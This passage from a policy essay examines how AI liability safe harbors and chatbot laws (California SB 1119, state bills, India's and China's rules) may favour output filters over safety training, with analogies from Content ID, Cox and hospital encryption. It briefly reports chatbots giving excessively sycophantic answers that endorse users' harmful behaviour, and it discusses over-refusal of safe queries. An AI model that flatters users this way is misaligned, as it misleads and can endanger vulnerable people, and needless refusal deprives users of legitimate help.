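In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours. A company whose filter often missed harmful output could have broken that law even if its protocol looked good. The bill would therefore have given companies an incentive to use any method that worked, including training.

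SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, moves somewhat in that direction. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that it requires independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, sue. The version before the Assembly committee in July required operators to assess the risks of a chatbot's design and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It also required measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, discouraging children from taking breaks, or giving "excessively sycophantic" responses.

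The ban on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is the part most likely to affect training. The committee traced the behaviour to the stage after pretraining when developers use human feedback to make a model helpful. It cited a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A filter that checks one answer at a time would not reliably catch sycophancy, because a flattering sentence may be harmless by itself but dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality. A developer would probably have to change how it rewards the model during training.

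Other parts of SB 1119 don't require changes to the model. The July version limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that the signed package limits chatbot sessions. Unlike a safe harbor, the July version would not have protected compliant companies from other claims, because its duties were cumulative with those in other laws.

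### Google's part in the state bills

NPR reported in September 2026 that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, and its headline named Google as a drafter. NPR also reported that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six of these bills in March. They closely resembled a new Oregon law but added terms that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover Google and Meta. The bills also restricted who could sue, and the strictest allowed only the state attorney general to enforce them. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Transformer did not establish who wrote the exemptions, and neither Google nor the sponsors answered its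 questions. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said it had not seen any model bill. It objected to the bills' rules on identifying minors because they could lead companies to adopt intrusive age checks.

Four of the six bills became law, in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho, though legislators could have amended them before passage. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska enacted a different one. An exempt company is protected without having to add a filter, produce a document or change its training. Weak enforcement has a similar effect on covered companies because it lowers their baseline liability and makes every kind of precaution less worthwhile.

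Google favours rules that a company could meet entirely in the software around a model. Its *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for a federal law that mandates disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, bans gamified rewards, and requires "pause-and-direct" protocols for queries about self-harm. These proposals are evidence of which rules Google prefers, but not of how it divides its safety budget.

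### Federal limits on what states can regulate

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that recommends barring states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The framework sets no conditions for this protection. If a criminal used a model to commit fraud, the state could not hold the developer liable for the criminal's conduct, whether or not the developer filtered the model's outputs. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

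The framework could nonetheless push state law toward filters. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, Tran (2026) argues that a specific mandate such as SB 243's crisis protocol would probably survive, because compliance depends only on whether the operator built the protocol. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards would be easier to challenge, since a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what users did. States might then write narrow mandates that they can defend. Tran notes that this could produce more precise rules as well as less ambitious ones.

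The framework also says that states should not regulate the development of AI, and a bipartisan House draft took up that idea in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. For three years, it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". During that time, states could regulate only how people use models or what they produce. This could steer states away from regulating training more than any existing safe harbor does, unless the federal rules filled the gap. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

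Later proposals vary widely. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care can cover training, because a court may ask what a reasonable company would have done at any stage. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Two bills about children have advanced further. The House passed the KIDS Act on June 30, and in May a Senate committee approved the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from AI companions, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026). At the end of November, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for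 harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Automated blocking in India

Indian law ties protection to automated blocking more directly. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act shields online intermediaries from liability for other people's content if they exercise due diligence. Since February 20, 2026, amended rules have extended that diligence to "synthetically generated information", which means artificial audio, images and video that look or sound real. A service that lets users create such material must take reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to prevent unlawful kinds, such as child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and forged documents. It must also label the synthetic material it allows.

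A service that knowingly lets unlawful synthetic material through fails the diligence test and can lose its legal protection. The rules also clarify that a service does not lose protection by removing material with automated tools. They do not prevent a developer from meeting the duty through training, for example by leaving sexual images out of an image generator's training data. But the method they name is automated tools, which a service can add to a finished model.

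The definition of synthetic material does not include text, so this duty does not cover a chatbot's written answers. Section 79 protects intermediaries that handle other people's information, and a company whose own model generates the image may not count as one.

### Test scores in China

China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The technical standard for those assessments requires tests of both the training data and the outputs. Under the 2024 version, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025, a developer must sample a data source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the full collection, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks a larger sample.

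Output filters cannot help a developer pass those checks, but the checks are loose for very large datasets. A developer with a billion items could pass with about 40 million unacceptable ones still in the data. The checks can help remove bad sources, but they are poorly suited to finding a few documents on making a weapon or one novel that the model might memorize.

For outputs, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. In the notation used earlier for false alarms, the last requirement is

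$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{safe}) \leq 0.05.$$

China's rule is one of the few that quantify over-blocking. A developer can meet the required output scores with filters, training or both. Because "safe" partly means politically acceptable to the Chinese government, a high score also reflects censorship. The same method of testing for both unsafe answers and over-blocking would work with a different list of questions.

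### How far the premise holds

The table covers rules that protect companies as well as rules that only impose duties.

| Rule | What earns protection or counts as compliance | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US) | Model card, model specification and documentation of limits | Not enacted | Disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Safety protocol and transparency report | Stalled since May 2026 | Not directly; following EU safety requirements also counts |
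| California SB 53 | Similar documents, without immunity | In force | Disclosure only |
| Texas AI governance act | Finding one's own violations by testing or recognised review | In force | Optional |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Risk assessment, evaluations and robust safeguards | In effect for signatories | Yes, as one of several safeguards |
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocol, disclosures and limits on sexual content | In force | No |
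| California SB 1119 | Child safety measures and independent audits | Signed in September 2026 | Indirectly, if the sycophancy rule survived |
| Other state chatbot laws | Mostly disclosures, self-harm protocols and protections for minors | Enacted in 14 more states by August 2026 | Not directly |
| White House framework | No condition | Recommendation to Congress | Would keep states out of AI development |
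| House draft of June 2026 | Addressing and disclosing catastrophic risks | Not enacted | Would bar state laws on model development for three years |
| India's IT Rules | Automated blocking and labels for synthetic media | In force | Optional |
| China's generative AI standard | Minimum scores on data and outputs | In force | Yes |

India's law comes closest to rewarding filters with legal protection, but only for realistic images, audio and video. American chatbot laws also favour measures at the output, but by penalizing companies that lack them. The American bills covering the largest disasters would mainly reward paperwork. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, a developer could have gained immunity without spending more on filters or training, so the main danger would have been too little safety work of any kind.

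The EU Code and the Chinese standard show that regulators can address training without prescribing exactly how companies do it. SB 3444 would have let a developer agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements in place of the bill's own. That option might have brought training into an American safe harbor, but a developer seeking the cheapest route to immunity could have published the documents the bill called for instead.

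## Why rewarding one visible measure can draw money from others

A company that gains legal protection from a filter could buy the filter and keep training its models as carefully as before. But it might also have reason to do less training, a problem economists first studied in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

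### Two tasks and one score

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, $t_1$, and higher-order thinking, $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer sees only a noisy score for the first task and pays a fixed wage plus an amount $\alpha$ for each point. The teacher does some work on thinking skills anyway, because a certain amount of teaching is enjoyable, but stops when more of it would become a burden. It follows that when the teacher puts more effort into basic skills, effort on thinking skills changes by

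$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$C_{22}$ is positive and measures how quickly extra work on thinking skills becomes tiring. $C_{12}$ measures how much harder that work gets when the teacher also does more on basic skills. If the two tasks compete for the same time and energy, $C_{12}$ is positive, and a stronger reward for test scores reduces effort on thinking skills. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the same reward increases effort on both.

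An employer who knows this will pay less for scores. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the value of better basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills lost. If that loss is large enough, the best rate is zero. The denominator lowers the rate further if scores are noisy ($\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk ($r$). Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case for a home-building contractor whose customer can measure how punctual the contractor is but not how careful. If careless work is worthless and punctuality and care draw on the same pool of effort, the customer should pay a fixed price and offer no bonus for finishing on time.

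For an AI company, the law corresponds to the employer, the filter to the measured task, and legal protection to the pay. The analogy is imperfect because a teacher's hours are limited, while a company can hire more engineers. Filters and safety training may still compete for effort where few people have the skills for both, but a safe harbor can reduce safety training even at a company with unlimited money and staff. Ordinary liability makes a company pay for harm whatever the cause, so the company benefits from anything that prevents harm, including safety training. A safe harbor removes part of that general incentive and adds one specific to the filter.

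### A worked example

In this invented example, a company expects its model to cause $100 million of harm. A good filter costs $2 million and stops 80% of the harm. A training-level measure costs $10 million and stops 75% of any remaining harm. Under full liability, the company pays for all the harm that still happens. Under the safe harbor, having a filter cuts that bill by 90%.

| Choice | Safety spending ($m) | Residual harm ($m) | Company's total cost, full liability ($m) | Company's total cost, safe harbor ($m) |
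|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter alone | 2 | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| Training alone | 10 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Both | 12 | 5 | 17 | 12.5 |

Under full liability, the company pays for both the filter and the training, because that gives it the lowest total cost, $17 million. With the safe harbor, the filter alone costs it $4 million and both measures cost $12.5 million, so it drops the training. Residual harm then rises from $5 million to $20 million.

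The company keeps the $10 million instead of spending it on a better filter. It still spends $2 million on filtering, so its total safety spending falls from $12 million to $2 million. The company is $13 million better off, but the people it harms bear $18 million of losses that they can't recover, whereas previously they could have recovered everything. The safe harbor leaves the company and the people it harms $5 million worse off overall.

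A weaker shield would not have this effect. Let $s$ be the share of liability that a filter removes. The company's total cost is then

$$2 + 20(1-s) \ \text{ with the filter alone, and } \ 12 + 5(1-s) \ \text{ with both.}$$

Adding training saves the company $15(1-s)$ million in liability and costs $10 million. The two amounts are equal when the discount $s$ is one third. Above that fairly modest level, the company in this example drops the training.

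A very strong shield can also lead the company to choose a worse filter. Suppose the law accepts any filter, and the company can buy a token one for $0.2 million that stops only 30% of the harm. This leaves $70 million of harm, so the token filter costs the company $0.2 + 70(1-s)$ million, including liability. The good filter costs $1.8 million more but reduces liability by a further $50(1-s)$ million. Once the shield exceeds 96.4%, that reduction is worth less than $1.8 million, and the company switches to the token filter. Full immunity for having a filter, whether or not it works, would exceed this threshold.

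### When a safe harbor displaces nothing

Few companies expect to pay for all the harm they cause. Some victims never find out what happened to them, and others can't prove it or can't afford to sue. If the company in the example would pay for only 10% of the harm even without a safe harbor, its total cost is $4 million with the filter alone and $12.5 million with both measures. These totals are the same as before, because the company cares only about the size of its bill, not the reason for it. It would never have paid for the training, so a safe harbor would not displace any.

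More generally, if the company expects to pay a share $b$ of the harm before any shield, training is worthwhile only while

$$15\,b\,(1-s) > 10.$$

A safe harbor can draw money away from training only if, without it, the company would expect to pay more than two thirds of the cost of the harm it causes ($b > 2/3$). *Cox v. Sony* lowered the share AI companies can expect to pay for users' infringing outputs, but not for claims over copying books to train models.

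Low baseline liability makes the token filter more attractive. When baseline liability is 10%, the company switches to that filter once the shield exceeds 64%, and residual harm rises from $20 million to $70 million. A safe harbor that accepts poor filters can therefore increase harm even if it draws no money away from training.

A company is also more likely to keep funding training if it makes filtering cheaper. A model that rarely produces harmful text might need a simpler filter, or one with a less sensitive threshold that blocks fewer harmless answers. If training halved the filter's cost to $1 million, the company would keep training until the shield reached 40% instead of 33%. Even a free filter would raise the tipping point only to about 47%, because the filter cost just $2 million to begin with. The savings could be much larger for a company that loses many customers because its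 filter blocks harmless answers.

Under the 90% shield, training saves the company only $1.5 million in liability, so it would need to bring in another $8.5 million to pay for itself, perhaps from customers who want a more reliable model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers likewise did some unrewarded work because they liked it. If the training had cost more than the $15 million in harm it prevented once the filter was in place, a company under full liability would rightly have skipped it too.

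### When one company trains the model and another sells it

When a small firm rents the model behind its chatbot, only the supplier has a training budget to cut. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a similar pair of companies in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A developer builds a general model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies agree at the start how to split the revenue. Each company's cost of improving safety grows with the square of the improvement.

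Laufer and colleagues prove that if both companies get some of the revenue, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard would. The developer knows the specialist has to meet the minimum anyway, so it can save money by doing less itself. This can happen only when the minimum is below the level the two companies would have reached without a rule.

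In the paper's example, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49 on an arbitrary scale when the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49. The division of revenue changes more, with the developer's share rising from half to about 88% and the specialist's profit disappearing. The same formulas give a bigger drop in safety if the companies always split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Under a minimum of 0.40, the developer profits most by spending nothing on safety, and the specialist raises it only to 0.40.

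Standards for both companies can work much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, because each can count on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules on the specialist backfired there too. The simulations varied the standards and the revenue split but used one simple set of costs throughout, so they don't show how often a real rule would backfire.

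Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches the opposite conclusion using a more recent model, in which one developer supplies several competing firms. A minimum standard for those firms never reduces the developer's safety investment and sometimes increases it. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. Tsoy's developer invests before negotiating its fee, so a safer AI model can earn it a higher fee. In the earlier model, the split is already fixed when the developer decides how much to invest. Contracts in the AI industry could follow either pattern, and neither paper tests its model on data from real companies.

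Neither model includes a safe harbor. Both study a minimum level of overall safety, which a firm could reach by filtering or by training, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's formulas do agree with the worked example that higher fines for accidents increase total safety investment, which implies that a shield against those costs would reduce it.

### Hospitals and encrypted data

U.S. states have already tried a safe harbor for one visible safety measure, encryption. By the end of 2008, most states required organizations to notify people whose personal data they had lost. Many of those laws exempted encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key, often even if the key had been lost too. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, used the differences between states to study 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008.

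Hospitals responded to the exception by adopting more encryption. In states that had the exception, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it, compared with a rise from 50% to 54% in states whose laws had no blanket exception. Some of the faster growth may have been catching up, since the first group started lower. But Miller and Tucker found that the exception brought no extra growth in encryption in states whose breach laws did not cover hospitals.

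Publicized data losses did not fall. On average, a hospital had a 1.9% chance of one each year. Among hospitals of similar size and with similar computer systems, those with encryption had a chance about 0.4 percentage points higher. Hospitals that feared a breach might have been the most eager to encrypt, which would make encryption look worse than it was. Miller and Tucker therefore estimated the effect from the encryption that the legal exceptions had prompted, and the increase was larger, at 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9). They suggest that hospitals may encrypt less thoroughly when they do it for a legal benefit than when they want to protect their patients.

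The additional losses came mainly from insider fraud and missing equipment, although only the rise in fraud was statistically clear in the second analysis. Encryption does little against an employee who has the password. It also fails when staff are careless. In Detroit, a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse who had kept the username and password with the computer.

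The study is good evidence that organizations will adopt a visible measure to gain legal protection, but much weaker evidence that they then neglect other measures. Miller and Tucker had no data on staff training or access controls, so they could not tell whether hospitals had cut either. They suggest that encryption made people careless, but call this explanation speculative. They also counted publicized losses, not the harm that followed. If thieves can't read the data, a hospital could have more breaches and still do less harm to its patients.

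A hospital buys encryption software from a supplier, while a large AI developer can build both its filters and its models, possibly with some of the same people. Competition for skilled staff could therefore be stronger at the AI company. But an AI developer also has commercial reasons to improve its models, whereas a hospital has no such reasons to tighten access to its records.

### Cars built for one dummy

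Crash tests show more clearly what happens to the parts of safety that a rule doesn't measure. In the 1990s, a US rule began requiring cars to protect a dummy the size of an average man in side collisions. *Measurement for Dummies?* (Wu, 2025) compares deaths among people of different sizes before and after the change. In data from more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007, the risk of death fell by about 72% for people close to the dummy's size and by about 41% for everyone else (UCLA Anderson Review, *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*).

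Results varied by manufacturer. Wu identified companies that had a record of fixing safety problems before regulators forced them to and whose patents drew heavily on research into measurement and testing. Companies with both traits reduced deaths by about 54% across people of all sizes. Companies with neither reduced deaths by about 63% among people of the dummy's size, with no statistically significant improvement for others. These companies had mostly added steel and padding, which helped in the test but made the cars about 39 pounds heavier.

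Manufacturers showed similar habits in a later frontal crash test. *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars on crash protection, tested seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. It crashed them on the passenger side, which it did not rate at the time, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating there.

The car studies don't show that the tests made unmeasured safety worse. Passengers of other sizes gained less from the side-impact rule than those who matched the dummy, but on average they still gained a lot. The studies do suggest that the same rule can affect companies very differently. A developer that already measures what its models have memorized, and cares about the results, is more likely to keep working on training after the law has stopped rewarding that work.

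## What online platforms built to keep their legal protection

Internet companies, like carmakers, have responded very differently to the same rule. Section 512, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects them from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. YouTube built one of the world's largest filters while relying on this protection, even though the law doesn't require any filtering. The internet provider Cox adopted a written policy that the law required but barely enforced it.

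### What section 512 requires

Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code limits the copyright liability of services that carry internet traffic, make temporary copies, host users' material or link to other sites. To keep this protection, a host such as YouTube must promptly remove infringing material once it knows about it. It can also lose protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

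Most removals begin with a notice. The copyright owner identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The host must then remove the copy quickly. If the uploader objects in a formal counter-notice, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Hosts have little reason to question a notice, because they risk losing their legal protection if they ignore a valid one, but a host that removes lawful material in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure isn't liable to the uploader.

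Companies don't have to monitor their services or look for infringement to qualify for legal protection. Looking can create work for a host, because it must remove any infringing material it finds.

Two more conditions apply to all four activities. A company must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It must also accommodate "standard technical measures", tools that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. To count, a measure must come from a broad consensus of copyright owners and internet companies, be available to anyone on reasonable terms, and not impose substantial costs on the companies.

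Congress hoped the two sides would soon agree on such measures, as the film and electronics industries had done for copy protection on DVDs. The U.S. Copyright Office (2022) reported to two senators on why this had not happened, repeating its earlier finding that no technology had qualified. Many copyright owners said internet companies had an incentive to block a consensus, because any recognized measure would add a condition to the safe harbor. Google, Amazon and others replied that the internet had become too varied for standard measures and that voluntary tools worked better. The Office recommended loosening the definition but decided against having the government choose the measures. Whichever explanation is right, the condition gave companies no reason to build a filter, because they could veto any proposed measure.

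### Two other approaches

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, from 1996, protects platforms from most claims over users' posts, such as defamation, but not from copyright claims. Congress wrote it partly in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an online service. A New York court had decided that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened its message boards, and was therefore responsible for posts that accused a brokerage firm of fraud. CompuServe, a rival that did not screen, had won a similar case in 1991, so a company was safer if it moderated nothing.

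Section 230 removed that penalty by protecting companies that block objectionable material in good faith. It also protects companies from most claims over posts they leave up, whether or not they moderate.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive comes much closer to requiring a filter. It makes large services that share users' uploads directly liable for infringing ones. A service without a licence for a work can escape liability only by showing that it made its best efforts to get one and, if the owner supplied the necessary information, to keep the work unavailable. It must also remove copies after a notice and try to stop them from returning. Newer, smaller services have lighter duties.

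The directive rules out a general duty to monitor, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that large platforms would in practice need automatic recognition tools. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), summarizes the condition for YouTube as using state-of-the-art filtering. YouTube had been running such a filter for more than a decade by the time the EU adopted the directive.

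### How Content ID works

YouTube launched its filter, Content ID, in 2007. A copyright owner first supplies a reference file, which is a copy of the song, film or other work. The owner states which rights it holds in which countries and decides in advance what should happen to matching videos.

YouTube's software turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact record of features that identify the work. *"Standard Technical Measures" for UGC Websites* (Gallo, 2011) lists tempo, tone, pitch and colour among the features such systems can use. The software then scans users' uploads for matches. With music, it looks first for the same recording and, if it finds none, for the same melody, which can reveal a cover version. The software has to tolerate some changes because some uploaders mirror the picture or shift the pitch to avoid detection. YouTube acknowledges that too much tolerance would match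 works that are merely similar.

When the software finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the action the owner has chosen. The owner can block the video, leave it up and track its viewing figures, or run advertisements on it and collect revenue, and can choose different actions for different countries. A claim usually affects only the video, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, whereas a formal removal request can also put a strike against the uploader's channel.

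An uploader can dispute the claim, which lapses if the owner doesn't respond within 30 days. If the owner upholds it, the uploader can appeal. The owner then has seven days to file a formal removal request, or the claim lapses. The dispute enters the procedure in section 512 only after that request. YouTube holds the advertising revenue until one side wins. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the point where the owner would have had to sue, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

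Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's transparency report. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Yet only 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID, while 295,531 sent removal requests through the ordinary web form.

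YouTube limits access to Content ID partly because one bad reference file can lead to thousands of false claims, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains. Direct access therefore goes mainly to record labels, film studios and others with large catalogues. Some smaller owners get access through an intermediary, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

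Google had invested more than $100 million in Content ID by November 2018, including staff and computing, its head of copyright wrote in *Protecting what we love about the internet* (Manara, 2018). According to VentureBeat, the total had been $60 million two years earlier, which implies that Google spent roughly $20 million a year in between. YouTube has since said it invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in copyright tools, including Content ID. Google published these totals while defending its record on piracy, and they don't show how much it spent on other ways of reducing infringement.

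### Why YouTube built a filter it didn't have to build

The timing suggests that licences and lawsuits both helped bring about Content ID. In September 2006, YouTube signed a deal with Warner Music and promised to build a system that could identify Warner's recordings. In March 2007, the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. Arnórsson and colleagues attribute Content ID to this suit and to similar threats from record labels, although YouTube was already planning some form of identification when it signed the Warner deal.

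YouTube argued that section 512 protected it, but nobody yet knew whether courts would apply the safe harbor to a site that earned advertising revenue from users' uploads. A filter reduced YouTube's legal risk, even though the statute didn't mention one. Viacom did not seek damages for the period after early 2008, when Content ID was in place. YouTube won twice in the trial court, with an appeal in between, and the companies settled in 2014.

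Revenue helps explain why YouTube kept expanding Content ID. Copyright owners chose to earn money from more than 90% of claims in 2025, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them $12 billion through the system. YouTube also keeps part of the advertising revenue, so an infringing video with a large audience can be worth more to both sides online than blocked. In late 2021, YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported that user uploads accounted for over 30% of the more than $4 billion the company had paid the music industry since March 2020.

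A company can therefore spend heavily on a filter even when no safe harbor requires one. YouTube's uncertainty about whether it qualified for protection may have mattered more than the written conditions. If an AI company builds an expensive output filter, that alone is weak evidence that a safe harbor was the reason, since customers, licensing partners and the threat of lawsuits could also lead it to build one.

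### Compliance on paper

Companies can also formally meet a legal condition while doing little else. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to US civil rights laws, which ban discrimination but let employers decide how to prevent it. Many created policies, complaint procedures and special offices. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they signal compliance whether or not they change how managers treat people.

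In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges had come to treat such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped define what the law required of them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) describes the resulting practices as appearing to prohibit discrimination but doing little to reduce it, and raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. A complaints office can work if its staff have the authority to act and exercise that authority, but it becomes compliance theatre if the employer keeps it for show and the discrimination continues.

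Cox's policy on repeat infringers is unusually well documented. BMG, a music publisher, sued Cox in 2014 over subscribers who shared its songs through BitTorrent, a method of exchanging files directly between computers. In *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described a policy with thirteen steps.

| Notice about the same subscriber | Cox's response |
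|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | A warning email |
| 8th and 9th | Access limited to a warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the subscriber called a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the subscriber spoke to a specialized technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and termination considered for the first time |

Few Cox subscribers were likely to be terminated, because the company counted only one notice per subscriber per day, limited how many it would process from each copyright owner, and reset the count every six months. Even the subscribers it terminated soon got their service back, a practice one email summarized as "DMCA = reactivate." The manager in charge told a colleague that after a termination "we have fulfilled the obligation of the DMCA safe harbor and can start over."

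Cox dropped this practice in September 2012, but it also nearly stopped terminating subscribers. Terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Over roughly the next two years, Cox issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but only 21 terminations. At least 17 of the 21 involved customers who had paid late or used too much bandwidth. Cox had a strict three-strike policy for excessive bandwidth use. In one case, a manager spared a customer who had already received a final warning, noting that the customer paid more than $400 a month.

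Cox also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent without reading them, because the notices included offers to settle with the subscriber for $20 or $30. The appeals court ruled that Cox had failed to carry out its policy in any meaningful way and could not use the safe harbor. But the court threw out a $25 million verdict against Cox and ordered a new trial because of errors in the jury instructions.

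The court looked beyond Cox's written policy, but it had the company's internal emails as evidence, and BMG sued five years after the earliest of them. One company's conduct also can't show how common such policies are. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, argues that courts have generally interpreted the repeat-infringer condition loosely, which would let some weak policies pass.

Cox's policy was too weak to earn the safe harbor, but it still helped the company defend itself in a separate suit, much as Edelman's theory would suggest. When the Supreme Court cleared Cox of contributory liability in that suit in 2026, it treated the company's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that Cox had discouraged infringement, according to Batliner and Wilson (2026) in *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means*.

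### Harassment training as a legal defence

Employers' programs against sexual harassment provide better data on whether a legally useful measure works. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled in two cases that employers could protect themselves from some suits over harassment by taking reasonable care to prevent and correct it. Employers commonly cite training and formal complaint procedures as proof of that care.

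Most companies had adopted these programs before the rulings. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020) reports that by 1997, 75% of American companies had mandatory training for all employees and 95% had complaint procedures. Companies had acted partly out of fear of lawsuits, and the Court then approved what they were already doing, which is the sequence Edelman described.

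*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) examines whether the programs worked, using data on 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Harassment is hard to measure, partly because training can lead people to recognize and report more of it. Harassment often drives women to quit, so Dobbin and Kalev used the share of managers who were women as an indirect measure. They estimated how that share changed after each workplace adopted a program, controlling for its other personnel policies and trends in its state and industry.

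After employers introduced training for all staff, which typically listed forbidden behaviour, the share of managers who were white women fell by more than 5% in relative terms over the next few years, equivalent to a fall from 20% of managers to about 19%. The share of women from other groups showed no clear change.

Complaint procedures did the most damage in workplaces that already had few women managers. There, the share of managers who were African American women fell by 14%, and the shares for Latina and Asian American women each fell by 10%. Dobbin and Kalev blame retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, about two-thirds of women who had reported harassment said they had suffered for it.

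Training for managers, which taught them to recognize early signs of harassment and intervene, had the opposite result. The share of white women in management then rose by more than 6%, and the shares of African American and Asian American women rose by about 5%.

These results are indirect, and employers chose when to adopt a program. A company where harassment was getting worse might have introduced training sooner, which would make the training look harmful. But that would not easily explain why gains followed training for managers while losses followed training for all staff. Employers could cite either kind in their defence, so the legal benefit gave them little reason to prefer the kind that seems to have worked.

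### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Platforms host material that other people make. YouTube can remove a video or close an account, but it can't change how someone makes the next video, so much of its work against infringement has to happen after the upload. Section 512's provision on terminating repeat infringers comes closest to acting on the source, and Cox avoided terminating them because it would lose revenue with each customer.

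Unlike a platform, an AI company builds the model that produces the content, so it could meet a filter condition while neglecting work on that model.

Like section 512, section 230 is a poor fit for AI companies because it covers information that someone else provided, while a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model.

The matching technology is easier to adapt to AI. OpenAI's filter against copied text, like Content ID, compares new material with a stored record of existing works. YouTube depends on copyright owners to supply reference files, but an AI developer already has access to its training text, so it could protect authors who have never asked for protection, including many too small to qualify for Content ID.

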